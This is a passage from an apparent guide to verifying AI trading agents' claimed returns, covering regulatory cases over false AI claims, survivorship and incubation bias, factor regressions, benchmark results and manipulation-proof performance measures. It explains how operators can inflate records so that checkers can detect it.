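The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 to use machine learning on its clients' data to help pick investments, a capability it did not have. It also found that Global Predictions, a San Francisco adviser, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its forecasts as AI-driven. The firms paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's announcement did not accuse either firm of inventing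 returns.

A settlement with Rimar Capital later that year was more relevant to track records. The SEC (2024) found that Rimar had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors for an adviser it falsely described as having an AI-driven trading platform. According to a later SEC document, the misrepresentations also covered the platform's performance. Rimar's two companies and two of the people behind them paid a total of $310,000.

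The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has concentrated on promises that customers would earn money with AI. In August 2025 it accused Air AI of falsely telling entrepreneurs and small businesses that buyers of its services were likely to earn substantial sums. MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reported a settlement on 24 March. The proposed order sets an $18 million judgment but requires the operators to pay only $50,000, because they cannot afford the rest. It would also ban Air AI from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. The order will take legal force if a judge approves it.

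Earlier FTC cases involved online shops. In 2023, the FTC charged the owners of Automators AI over promises of passive income from shops supposedly powered by AI, and they later agreed to surrender millions of dollars in assets. In a March 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that Click Profit had promised customers hundreds of thousands of dollars or more from shops on Amazon and other sites, and had falsely claimed to use advanced AI. Click Profit and its operators have since agreed to a proposed settlement that would require them to hand over cash and property.

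#### Unproven allegations

The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping company Nate, is about automation rather than returns. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's app completed online purchases with AI. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was "effectively zero", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The indictment also alleges that he restricted access to the internal dashboard showing this rate and told staff the figures were a trade secret.

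Quinn Emanuel adds the allegation that Saniger had investors' orders given priority so that the service would appear seamless to them. If so, an investor who tried the app would have learned little about how well it worked for ordinary customers. Anyone testing an agent by watching it work should therefore sample transactions that the operator did not know anyone would examine.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel said the criminal case and the SEC's parallel civil suit were both at an early stage, with a criminal status conference due on 5 November.

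In some newer cases, little trading allegedly took place. In the Texas case with the fictitious auditor, the SEC alleges that only about 3 per cent of investors' money reached cryptocurrency trading and that the account statements showed fake gains. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports an SEC suit over a supposed AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. If the allegations are true, confirming balances directly with a genuine custodian would probably have exposed both schemes.

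Other cases against AI companies have little to do with their AI's capabilities. An April 2026 indictment accuses two former executives of iLearningEngines, an AI education company, of misleading investors and lenders about its finances, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). More cases may follow, since the SEC's enforcement chief said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, as EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* reported.

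### What to request, and what a refusal means

A checker of the 84 per cent claim should ask the operator for:

- a signed list of every account and wallet the operator controlled during the period, including any used for hedging
- statements sent directly by the broker or custodian, from the day the account opened until now
- a file of all trades, with times, sizes, prices, fees and funding payments, plus the on-screen price at each decision
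- the agent's logs, with order numbers that match the broker's, and a record of every human approval or intervention
- bills for the model and data, and a count of staff hours
- a list of open positions on the last day, with the prices used to value them
- dated proof of when the operator fixed the start and end dates
- any audit report, including a description of what the auditor checked.

Xu and colleagues recommend similar records, including a protocol dated before the final test, a cost reconciliation for individual trades, and details of failed runs.

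The checker can then test whether the opening balance, plus deposits, minus withdrawals, plus the net trading result, equals the closing balance. In the invented account, $10,000 plus $1,500 minus $110 gives $11,390. If the totals don't match, something is missing or wrong. If they do, the checker can pick some trades at random, trace each one from the agent's log to the broker's record, and compare its price with the market price at the time of the trade.

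An honest operator may have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. A full trade history could let competitors copy the strategy, and an audit may cost more than a small account is worth. Disclosure could also violate customers' privacy. The DX Research Group, for example, publishes summary data from its second fleet but withholds the raw records because they identify users.

Most of these concerns allow a compromise. The operator could release trades after a delay, remove customers' names, or show the records to an outside accountant under a confidentiality agreement. Confirming a closing balance reveals almost nothing about a strategy, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to refuse to confirm one.

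If an operator refuses to provide even a confirmed balance, a checker should be more doubtful, because an operator with a genuine 84 per cent gain would benefit greatly from proof that is so easy to provide. The refusal doesn't prove fraud or show that the agent trades badly. But until the operator provides some evidence from an independent source, the 84 per cent is only the operator's claim and should carry almost no weight in a decision to invest.

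## Finding the agents that are missing from the record

Suppose the operator of the 84 per cent agent agrees to an audit, and the account passes. The broker confirms that it holds real money, the trades match the agent's logs and the totals add up. But the statement for the bank account that funded it shows 200 equal transfers on one morning, each to a different trading account. The operator had started 200 copies of the agent, all with the same model and harness, and announced the result of only one. The announcement is misleading without the other 199 results, even if every figure in it is correct.

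Survivorship bias means judging a group by the members still visible after the failures have gone. In this section, the missing members are agents. Papers on language models in finance often use the term for a different problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), for instance, uses it to mean testing a model only on companies that survived, which distorts backtests.

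### How failures drop out of view

An operator can usually hide a failed agent easily. A closed brokerage account drops off the operator's dashboard, which was the only place outsiders could see it. A wallet's trades stay on the blockchain, but few people will know whose wallet it was once the operator removes the link to it. An operator can also update an agent after a bad month, call it version 2 and restart the record from zero.

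Contest organisers can also keep failures out of the record, by not publishing a bad season or by ending one while the leaders are ahead. In Alpha Arena's first season, DeepSeek's model was at one point more than $13,000 up on its $10,000 stake, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, but it finished only $489 up. If the organiser had ended the season at the peak, it could have reported that the model more than doubled its money.

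*Incubation* means starting several records in private and publishing only some of them, usually the good ones. *Backfill* means adding an agent's or fund's earlier results to a public record when it joins. Operators with poor early results tend to leave them out or never join, so backfilled results are better than typical ones.

### What 200 copies without skill would produce

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) notes that even copies of an agent with identical settings make different trades, because a language model samples its answers, and the values of their accounts diverge over time.

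If no copy has any skill, each earns the benchmark return on average. If each copy's daily result varies around the benchmark with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, and the days are independent, their variances add up and the standard deviation over 60 days is 2.5 × √60, or 19.4 percentage points. About 32 of the 200 copies would then beat the benchmark by more than 19.4 points, and about as many would trail it by more than that.

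If the operator showed only the better half, the 100 visible copies would beat the benchmark by about 15.5 points on average, and the 100 hidden copies would trail it by the same amount. This is because the upper half of a normal distribution averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the mean.

Over the next 60 days, the visible copies would on average match the benchmark, because their luck would not carry over. If the operator then published a 120-day record that included the private first half, it would still show a lead of about 15.5 points, all of it from that private half.

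Real copies would probably make many of the same bets, which would narrow the gaps between their results. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the better half would beat the average copy by 10.9 points instead of 15.5. Shared luck could also put the whole batch well above or below the benchmark.

A lead of 15.5 points is far short of 84 per cent, but the 84 per cent includes whatever the market returned. The operator also picked the single best copy rather than half of them, which calls for a larger correction.

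### How large the effects were in investment funds

Finance researchers have also had to account for failures missing from the record. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1995) lists every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and follows each one forward, including through mergers. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001), by the same three researchers, uses this sample again. The sample contained 188 American share funds with at least $15 million each, 42 of which had merged into other funds by the end of 1993. The survivors' excess return averaged −0.13 per cent a year, compared with −2.88 per cent for the funds that disappeared.

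Elton and colleagues put the resulting bias at about 0.9 percentage points a year. The usual estimate of funds' excess return was about −0.7 per cent a year, so leaving out the dead funds could make a group that trailed the market appear to beat it.

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied 2,071 funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared. The missing funds had trailed the survivors by about 4 per cent a year. Survivorship bias was only 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples but reached about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tended to close after several poor years, so a short sample lost few of its failures. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, published by Dimensional, itself an asset manager, found a bias of 0.60 points a year in the median fund's excess return from 1991 to 2020.

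#### Incubation and backfill

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5 per cent, adjusted for risk. Once they opened to the public, they attracted more money and the advantage disappeared. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, the Darden School of Business' account of this research, reports that managers incubated almost a quarter of new funds between 1996 and 2005. One firm started about a dozen funds privately, and one of them reached historical returns of 30 per cent. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its public performance was mediocre.

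Private records probably benefited from more than luck. Managers of incubated funds could take bigger risks with the firm's own money and did not have to handle investors' deposits and withdrawals. *Star Creation*, a critique of the practice, adds that some companies subsidised these funds and stopped after the public launch. An agent's operator could do much the same by using an expensive model in private and a cheaper one for customers.

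However, Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds firms released had done badly during incubation. These releases were associated with lower risk and with types of fund that attracted a lot of money. A record that began in private is therefore a reason to ask about the operator's other records, but it does not prove that the operator chose this one for its returns.

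Hedge funds choose whether to report to commercial databases. Liang (2000), in *Hedge Funds*, compared two large databases and found a survivorship bias of more than 2 per cent a year. Backfill can inflate reported returns further. In a 2008 draft summarised by LeCompte, Rajesh Aggarwal and Philippe Jorion examined 923 funds from 1996 to 2006 and estimated that backfill overstated performance by about 5 per cent a year. To avoid it, they used funds that had begun reporting within 180 days of starting. Even these funds had an excess return of 4.31 per cent in their first year, which fell to 0.38 per cent after the second, so backfill did not explain all of new funds' early success.

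#### Winners that seem to keep winning

When failures are missing from the record, agents can appear to stay ahead month after month even if none of them has skill. Brown and colleagues (1992) showed this effect with simulated funds in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997) repeated the simulation in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*. They created 600 funds with no skill but different levels of risk and removed the worst tenth each year, which left 393 after four years. Survivors in the better half one year tended to do better again the next. Risky funds could survive only by avoiding bad years, so those still in the sample had good results in several years.

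Real mutual funds did not quite fit this explanation. When Hendricks and colleagues sorted the simulated survivors into eight groups, the worst group went on to do better than the groups just above it. Among real funds, later performance rose fairly steadily from the worst group to the best, which suggests that some persistence was genuine. Carhart and colleagues found that removing dead funds weakened the evidence of persistence in their data. Leaving out failures can therefore make persistence look stronger or weaker, so a streak among visible agents is hard to interpret until the missing agents are added back to the sample.

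### Why agents are easier to drop than funds

An operator can cheaply manufacture a good-looking record by running many copies of an agent and showing only the best one. Each copy needs only an account and some computing, whereas a mutual fund needs lawyers, staff and a public filing. Inference for 200 copies making 240 decisions each would cost about $1,000 at the price of the Qwen model in the DX Research Group's replay. The operator also gets most of the stakes back, because copies without skill lose only their trading costs on average.

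Agents also disappear faster than funds. Carhart and colleagues found that 3.6 per cent of funds vanished in an average year. In the DX Research Group's second fleet, users had created between 500 and 599 agents within about ten weeks, but only 91 to 117 were active at a time. Some of the others may have been inactive because their owners lost interest. But an operator can also close a copy after one bad week, so the bias in a one-year sample of agents may not be as small as it is for funds.

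The differences between agents are also larger than those between funds. A standard deviation of 2.5 per cent a day against the benchmark comes to about 40 per cent a year, far more than is usual for a diversified share fund. The fund studies are good evidence about the direction of the bias, but their estimates of its size are probably much too low for agents.

Agents are easier to judge than funds in one respect. Copies with the same model and harness have the same ability, whereas a fund that closed may have had a worse manager than one that survived. The losing copies are as informative about the agent as the winning one, so the average of all 200 is a much better estimate than the 84 per cent of what a new customer should expect.

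### Eleven arenas and their median models

In public contests, the losers are usually visible, at least while the contest lasts. A May 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by ThinkAdvisor, described 11 market-related arenas tracked by Jim Moran's blog, Flat Circle. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model was profitable in only two.

One profitable model in every arena is weak evidence of skill. In a later round of Alpha Arena, eight models each entered four two-week competitions trading American technology shares. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. If eight independent models each had a 6 in 32 chance of making money, at least one would do so 81 per cent of the time. Models trading the same market are not independent, which lowers that figure somewhat, but a profitable model would still be unsurprising.

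One lucky entrant distorts the median less easily than the mean. In Alpha Arena's first season, the winner gained 22 per cent, while the six models lost 30 per cent on average and the median loss was 44 per cent. A headline about the winner would have given a very poor idea of how the models did as a group.

Flat Circle's count measures profit, though, and a model can make money in a rising market while trailing an index fund. The count may itself have survivorship bias, since an arena that closed without publishing anything would be hard to include. Bloomberg reports that arenas tend to be short-lived, perhaps because the models mostly lose money, and that many organisers use them to launch other products. Those organisers have an interest in promoting a winner.

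### Owners who keep quiet about success

In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (2026), Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that successful agents will be missing from the record as well as failed ones. He considers the results of public trading bots so far "indistinguishable from random". But he thinks outsiders could eventually build agents that work, and that they would soon learn that trading profits are worth more than followers on social media. Hedge funds already have good reason to say little about how they use language models in research.

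Traders with a profitable agent have a reason to keep it private, because a strategy in a competitive market usually earns less once others copy it. Moran adds that agents in the arenas lack proprietary research and get worse execution than a large fund would, and he expects that the same agents would do better inside one. Poor public results are therefore weak evidence that no AI agent can trade profitably.

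However, we would also expect silence if nobody had a working agent, so silence can't count as evidence that such agents exist. Some successful owners would also have reasons to speak. Someone with a profitable agent and only $10,000 needs investors to earn much from it, and they will want to see a record, although the owner could show it to them privately.

Izydorczyk's argument also doesn't support an operator who does publish. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 operators have agents that work, and that a tenth of the other 990 get impressive results by luck. If all of them publish, 10 of the 109 impressive records come from working agents, or about 1 in 11. If half of the operators with working agents don't publish, the share falls to 5 in 104, or about 1 in 21. Hidden successes therefore make a published record less credible, and the operator of the 84 per cent agent can't use them to offset hidden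 failures.

### Rebuilding the full list

A checker should copy Elton, Gruber and Blake's method by identifying the agents that existed at the start and following each one to the end. Working backwards from today's dashboard will miss most of the failures. No single source is likely to be complete, so the checker needs to combine several.

1. **Define who counts.** The simplest rule is to include every agent that received money between two dates, even if it never traded. The choice affects the total: the DX Research Group's real-money fleet, whose full population is on record, had 3,505 funded vaults but 3,454 active ones.

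2. **Follow the money.** On a public blockchain, the checker can find the address that funded the known wallet and list every other address it paid around that time. Equal sums, similar trades and balances that return to the same place all suggest a common owner. The trail often stops at an exchange, which pays thousands of unrelated customers from the same addresses. For brokerage accounts, the operator's bank statements do the same job, and in the invented case they exposed the 200 copies.

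3. **Collect registrations.** Brokers and exchanges can supply lists of sub-accounts and access keys, including closed ones. Contest organisers can supply entry lists. If a platform numbers its agents in order, gaps may point to missing ones, although they could belong to other operators.

4. **Search old leaderboards.** Web archives and press reports may preserve names that a live page has since dropped. ForkLog's article lists the final balances of all six models in Alpha Arena's first season, and also notes that the contest's own website showed even worse figures, so it is worth saving more than one version. A leaderboard that showed only the top 20 will not reveal agents that did badly from the start.

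5. **Compare the list with logs and bills.** Logs should identify the account behind each decision, as the DX Research Group's do. The model provider's bill gives a rough check on the total. If one copy makes 240 calls in 60 days, a bill for 48,000 calls suggests about 200 copies, though some of the calls may have been for tests.

6. **Find a final result for every agent.** Elton, Gruber and Blake discovered that a database sold as free of survivorship bias listed all the funds but lacked many of their returns. Of 154 small funds, 51 had no monthly returns at all, and 50 of those had merged or closed. For an agent that stopped early, the checker should record its balance on the last day and treat the money as cash from then on.

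7. **Put limits on what is still unknown.** Suppose 180 copies gained 2 per cent on average and the results of the other 20 have disappeared. If those 20 broke even, the average for all 200 is a gain of 1.8 per cent. If they lost everything, it is a loss of 8.2 per cent. The checker should report both figures.

Evans found that filters based on a fund's age and the date it received its ticker symbol removed incubation bias, but screening out small funds did not. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to count only the days after its record became public. This works even when the operator won't disclose the private copies, as long as outsiders saved the list of public agents on the first day and kept following the ones that later disappeared.

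## Separating skill from market exposure and hidden risk

Some of the 84 per cent may have come from the market rather than the agent. Suppose the market rose 12 per cent over the 60 days, again adding up daily returns, and the agent borrowed enough to always keep three times the account's equity (its own money) invested in it. Someone who held the same positions without making any decisions would have gained 3 × 12, or 36 points, before interest on the loan. Skill might explain the remaining 48 points, or 0.8 points a day.

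### Measuring exposure with a regression

Someone who has an account's daily returns but not its positions can estimate its market exposure with a regression, which finds the straight line that best relates the account's returns to the market's.

1. Calculate the account's return for each day after all costs, leaving out deposits and withdrawals, and the market's return over the same hours. If the hours differ, as with a cryptocurrency account valued at midnight and a share index valued at the New York close, the exposure will usually look smaller than it was.
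2. Subtract the return on cash, such as short-term government bills, from both.
3. Choose the factors, which are the daily returns of simple portfolios that stand for the market or for a style of investing. rta-bench-1, the benchmark that Jackson Wang built for *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses four. They are the market (an S&P 500 fund minus cash), size (small companies minus that fund), growth (the Nasdaq 100 minus that fund) and momentum (recent winners minus recent losers).
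4. Fit the equation below by least squares, which picks the values of α and β that make the squared errors add up to as little as possible.

yₜ = α + β₁mₜ + β₂sₜ + β₃gₜ + β₄wₜ + eₜ

- yₜ is the account's return on day t, minus cash.
- mₜ, sₜ, gₜ and wₜ are that day's returns on the market, size, growth and momentum factors.
- β₁ to β₄ are the account's exposures to those factors.
- α is the excess return, as a daily average.
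- eₜ is the error on day t, and the errors average zero.

When the market is the only factor, α is the account's average return minus β₁ times the market's average return. In the example, the account averaged 1.4 per cent a day, the market averaged 0.2 per cent and β₁ is 3, so α is 1.4 − 0.6, or 0.8 per cent a day. Regression software also reports a t-statistic, which is α divided by its standard error. By convention, researchers call α significant if its t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2.

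Style factors can shrink the remainder further. If recent winners had beaten recent losers by 10 per cent over the 60 days, a momentum exposure of 1.5 would explain another 15 points. The example assumes that style factors explain none of the return, so 48 points remain. The choice of market index matters even more. An agent that held cryptocurrency through a boom will show little exposure to the S&P 500 and a very large α, most of which would disappear if the checker used a cryptocurrency index instead.

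### When exposure changes during the record

A single regression gives the average exposure over the whole record, and an operator can exploit this. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) constructs a fund that holds twice its value in American shares from January 1926 to June 1968, then bets against the market at the same size until December 2010. Its overall exposure is therefore zero, but by mid-1968 it has grown 226-fold through leverage alone. If the operator quoted that gain alongside an exposure of zero, all of it would look like skill.

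A checker with the daily positions can avoid this by multiplying each day's exposure by that day's market return and adding up the results. The difference between this total and what a constant average exposure would have earned is the amount the agent gained by changing its exposure. Foster and colleagues count successful market timing as a form of skill, and a customer would presumably agree. But if the agent raised its exposure only once, just before a rally, there is only one piece of evidence about its timing.

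### How much exposure explains in tests of AI agents

rta-bench-1 simulates trading in three periods of the American stock market: a rising market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Six models from four companies started with $100,000 and chose among 56 large stocks. They made decisions after every fifth market close, could hold at most 10 stocks and could not bet on falls. The harness showed them prices, indicators and headlines, and filled their orders at the next day's opening price, with costs.

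None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant excess return, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78 per cent of the return, measured by the absolute size of each component. A single run is weak evidence, because the typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year and an excess return would have had to be about 14 points to be significant. The average excess return across all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, which leaves little room for a positive average.

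Returns alone would have made some of these agents look more skilled than they were. In 2022 all six models lost less on average than the index fund, which fell 18.6 per cent, but they had only 44 per cent of their money in stocks on a typical day. Their timing was poor in the 2020 crash. They held 69 per cent in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14 per cent at its low in March and only 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

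Exposure also complicates claims that a new prompt has improved an agent. In a pilot with three models and a shorter list of investments, Wang added four risk rules to the prompt, and the sum of daily returns rose by 9.0 points on average. The choice of stocks accounted for only 1.0 point of this, and nearly all the rest came from how much the agents held in stocks and when.

#### Testing decisions against random choices

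A year of trading produces one total return but may contain hundreds of decisions, and rta-bench-1 tests each decision separately. If an agent bought shares in a bank on 3 March, the test replaces the bank with a random company from the same sector, but keeps the date and still treats the trade as a purchase. It does the same for every other decision, then averages how the stocks performed against the index fund over the five trading days after each decision. A sale counts as good if the stock then trailed the fund. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of results for a trader who chose the same days and sectors as the agent but picked the stocks at random.

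An agent without skill should land at the 50th percentile of that range on average, and the 91 runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, whereas chance would put four or five in each group. The stocks that agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32 per cent over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell too early. Wang also compared each portfolio with versions that kept its daily weights but held different stocks, and the real portfolios averaged the 48th percentile.

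The test needs only a trade log and market prices, so a checker could run it on a live account without calling the model again. It doesn't measure skill at choosing a sector or a day, because the random choices have the same sector and day as the agent's. It also doesn't match stocks by volatility, so an agent that prefers volatile stocks could beat the random choices in a rising market without any skill. For a cryptocurrency account, a checker could swap each coin for another of similar volatility.

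These findings apply to general-purpose agents that used one basic prompt and public information, with no trading signal. The agents traded weekly and made each decision in a single call, without tools or long-term memory. All fills were simulated, and the 56 companies are today's largest, which inflates the returns available in the earlier periods. An agent with private data or a much faster news feed might do better. Still, the results are good reason to expect that an ordinary agent's profit came mostly from market exposure, unless its operator can show otherwise.

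#### A second test on Chinese stocks

Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. For each day of their simulation, they regressed individual stocks' returns on nine style measures, such as momentum and volatility, to find what each style earned. They then used the agent's holdings that day to divide its return into a market part, a style part and a remainder for stock selection, so the method accounts for changing exposures.

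Nine of the ten models had negative selection returns. The table shows four of them, in percentage points averaged over repeated runs.

| Model | Market | Style | Selection | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Qwen3.6-Plus's median run gained 85 per cent while the index gained 37 per cent, but market and style exposure explain its whole average return. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest median return but ranked sixth on selection. Gaps as small as the one between 0.2 and −0.7 mean little with so few runs. The agents saw only price data for large Chinese companies, so the test doesn't measure how well they would use news or company accounts.

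### Smooth records that hide rare losses

A regression measures only the risks that showed up during the record. Someone who sells an option may collect a small payment now in return for promising to pay a large sum if an unlikely event happens. Someone who pays 99 cents for a prediction market contract that will be worth $1 unless something unlikely happens is taking a similar risk. Both strategies produce many small gains until the event occurs.

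An agent that can't predict anything could earn 0.8 per cent a day by selling insurance against unlikely events. Suppose it has $10,000 and finds an event with a 0.79 per cent chance of happening that day. It sells $10,080 of insurance against the event for the fair price of $80, which gives it exactly enough money to cover the payout. It loses everything if the event happens, but otherwise it keeps the $80 and does the same the next day with a slightly larger account.

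The agent has about a 62 per cent chance of lasting 60 days, in which case its account grows by about 61 per cent with no losing days. In the other 38 per cent of cases, it loses everything. Its average final balance across both outcomes is the original $10,000.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves the general rule behind this. A fund manager with no skill who can sell options at fair prices can beat a benchmark by any chosen factor x with probability 1/x. The money set aside to cover the options can stay invested in the benchmark, so the gains from the options come on top of the benchmark's return. Here x is 1.008 to the 60th power, or about 1.61, so the probability is about 62 per cent.

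A longer record helps most in exposing faked returns when the claimed return is large. A manager faking 0.8 per cent a day would have only about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a full year, while one faking an extra 5 per cent a year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Reporting returns daily instead of yearly doesn't change these odds.

An operator can profit from such a strategy even though customers gain nothing on average. Foster and Young describe a manager, Oz, whose $100 million fund gains 15.5 per cent in a good year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing almost everything. He charges 2 per cent of the fund each year and a fifth of any gain above the return on government bonds. Over five years he can expect more than $19 million in fees, and he has a 59 per cent chance of not being exposed in that time.

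#### Doubling after losses

An agent can hide the same kind of risk without options by doubling its bet after each loss. Suppose it starts each day with $10,000 and a $100 bet, and stops once it wins. Each bet is as likely to win as to lose. A win recovers the day's losses and leaves a profit of $100, which the operator withdraws. Six losses in a row cost $6,300, which leaves too little for the seventh bet of $6,400. The chance of this is 1 in 64 on any day, so the agent has about a 39 per cent chance of making $100 on all 60 days, a total gain of $6,000, or 60 per cent of the stake. The daily returns wouldn't show the doubling, because it happens within the day, but the trade file would show bets growing after losses.

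Both patterns can arise without intent to deceive. An operator who keeps the version of an agent with the smoothest record may unknowingly select one that sells insurance or chases its losses.

#### A fund with a famous Sharpe ratio

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows that a manager with no skill can raise their Sharpe ratio by selling options that pay out only after large market moves. For a manager who already has a track record, the best way to raise the ratio further includes borrowing more after poor results.

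Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted of having the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Its manager reportedly promised profits of 1 to 2 per cent a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks behind its options fell more than 30 per cent. Its strategy apparently included selling options that insured other investors against a market fall. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million.

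Goetzmann and colleagues also provide a benchmark for suspicious ratios by imagining analysts who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the coming year. A fund that split its money equally among these analysts would have had an annual Sharpe ratio of only 4.26. An agent that trades often can legitimately exceed this because it makes many more separate bets. But if an agent claims a much higher ratio from holding ordinary shares for months, a checker should look closely at its positions.

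### Measures that are harder to manipulate

Foster and colleagues designed a test that accounts for the risk of a total loss that hasn't happened yet. It removes the market's contribution from each period's return and compounds what is left. Without skill, one dollar should grow to one dollar on average. A quantity that averages 1 and can't fall below zero has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20, so the test requires 20-fold growth to rule out luck and hidden risk at the usual 5 per cent level.

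The new test was tried on an invented fund that held the S&P 500 and used options to add 2 per cent every six months, at the risk of losing everything. The standard regression gave a t-statistic of 17.05, which looks like overwhelming evidence of skill. Under the new test, a manager without skill had up to a 14 per cent chance of producing a record that good.

The excess return in the 84 per cent claim compounds to about 1.61, far short of the 20 needed to pass. At 0.8 per cent a day, the agent would need about 376 trading days, or a year and a half, to reach 20. The basic test is so strict that many skilled agents would fail it. It makes most sense when an operator refuses to show the positions. If the positions show steady bet sizes and no options, the ordinary regression is more informative.

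The score in Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, takes another approach by penalising large losses heavily. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula:

Θ = ln[(1/T) × Σ((1 + rₜ)/(1 + fₜ))^(1 − ρ)] / ((1 − ρ)Δt)

Here T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years, rₜ is the account's return in period t, and fₜ is the return on cash in that period. The sum Σ is over all periods. The investor's risk aversion is ρ, usually between 2 and 4. The result, Θ, is the yearly return above cash that a risk-free investment would need to be equally attractive to that investor.

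With ρ at 3, the score is roughly the average return above cash minus one and a half times the variance. For the invented account, which averages 1.4 per cent a day, the score turns negative when the standard deviation of daily returns exceeds about 9.7 per cent. Just above that level, the account would still grow, but a cautious investor would prefer cash. If the account loses everything in a single day, it gets the worst possible score.

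Managers without useful information can't raise their expected score by selling options or smoothing their reported returns. They can still get a high score by luck, because the formula includes only losses that have occurred. The insurance-selling agent would score very well if it had no large loss in its 60 days.

Rácz also describes a "doubt ratio" for flagging suspicious records, roughly twice the average return above cash divided by the variance, plus 1. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios above 150. An account that averages 0.8 per cent a day above cash with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent would have a ratio of about 641. Real skill can also produce a high ratio, so a high ratio is a reason to inspect the positions but doesn't prove manipulation.

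*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), a later article by Foster and Young, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using returns alone. Postponing or clawing back bonuses doesn't solve the problem unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

A checker should therefore ask for every position the agent held, including options, and calculate what the account would have lost if the market had suddenly fallen by 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The account in the example had three times its equity in the market, so a 30 per cent fall would have wiped out 90 per cent of its equity, even without options. The checker should also look for bets that grow after losses.

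### Simple strategies that every claim should face

A profitable agent may still have done worse than a strategy that needs no AI. These returns from rta-bench-1, in per cent, show why one comparison is not enough. The top row gives the highest average return any model achieved in each period when the harness hid company names and dates.

| Strategy | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best model | 8.1 | 1.4 | 25.4 |
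| Index fund | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| Equal weights | 11.4 | −12.4 | 40.1 |
| Trend rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |

The index fund used for comparison should match the agent's market exposure, so the claimed 84 per cent return should be compared with the leveraged index return of 36 per cent, less interest, rather than the unleveraged 12 per cent.

An equal-weight portfolio puts the same amount into everything the agent was allowed to buy, which shows how much of the agent's return came from the list itself. In 2020, an equal-weight portfolio of the 56 stocks gained more than twice as much as the index fund, because the list contains companies that later became or remained very large. The best model beat the index fund that year but did not beat the equal-weight portfolio.

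A trend rule buys what has been rising and sells it when the rise ends, for example when the average price over recent weeks drops below the average over several months. It requires no forecast and costs almost nothing to run. In rta-bench-1, it beat every model in 2026 and 2020, though not in 2022. An operator whose agent mostly buys recent winners should have to show that the agent beats such a rule.

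Random choice at matched exposure is the hardest comparison to set up. A checker simulates perhaps 1,000 accounts that pick investments at random but match the agent's daily market exposure, trading frequency and costs. For the 84 per cent claim, each account would keep three times its equity in the market throughout the 60 days. If 200 of the 1,000 also gained at least 84 per cent, the agent's choices would look ordinary despite the profit.

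## Allowing for luck in a single record

Subtracting the market's contribution from the 84 per cent claim left an excess return of 0.8 per cent a day, or 48 points over 60 trading days. Even if the operator ran only one copy of the agent, the figures are true and the account took no hidden risks, luck could still have produced much of the 48 points. An agent without skill has an excess return of zero on average, but over any 60 days it will finish above or below zero, and the more its daily results vary, the further from zero it is likely to finish.

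### The standard error of an excess return

The standard error of an average is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. For n independent days with a standard deviation of s, it is s/√n. In the example, s is 2.5 per cent, so the standard error is 2.5/√60, or 0.32 per cent a day.

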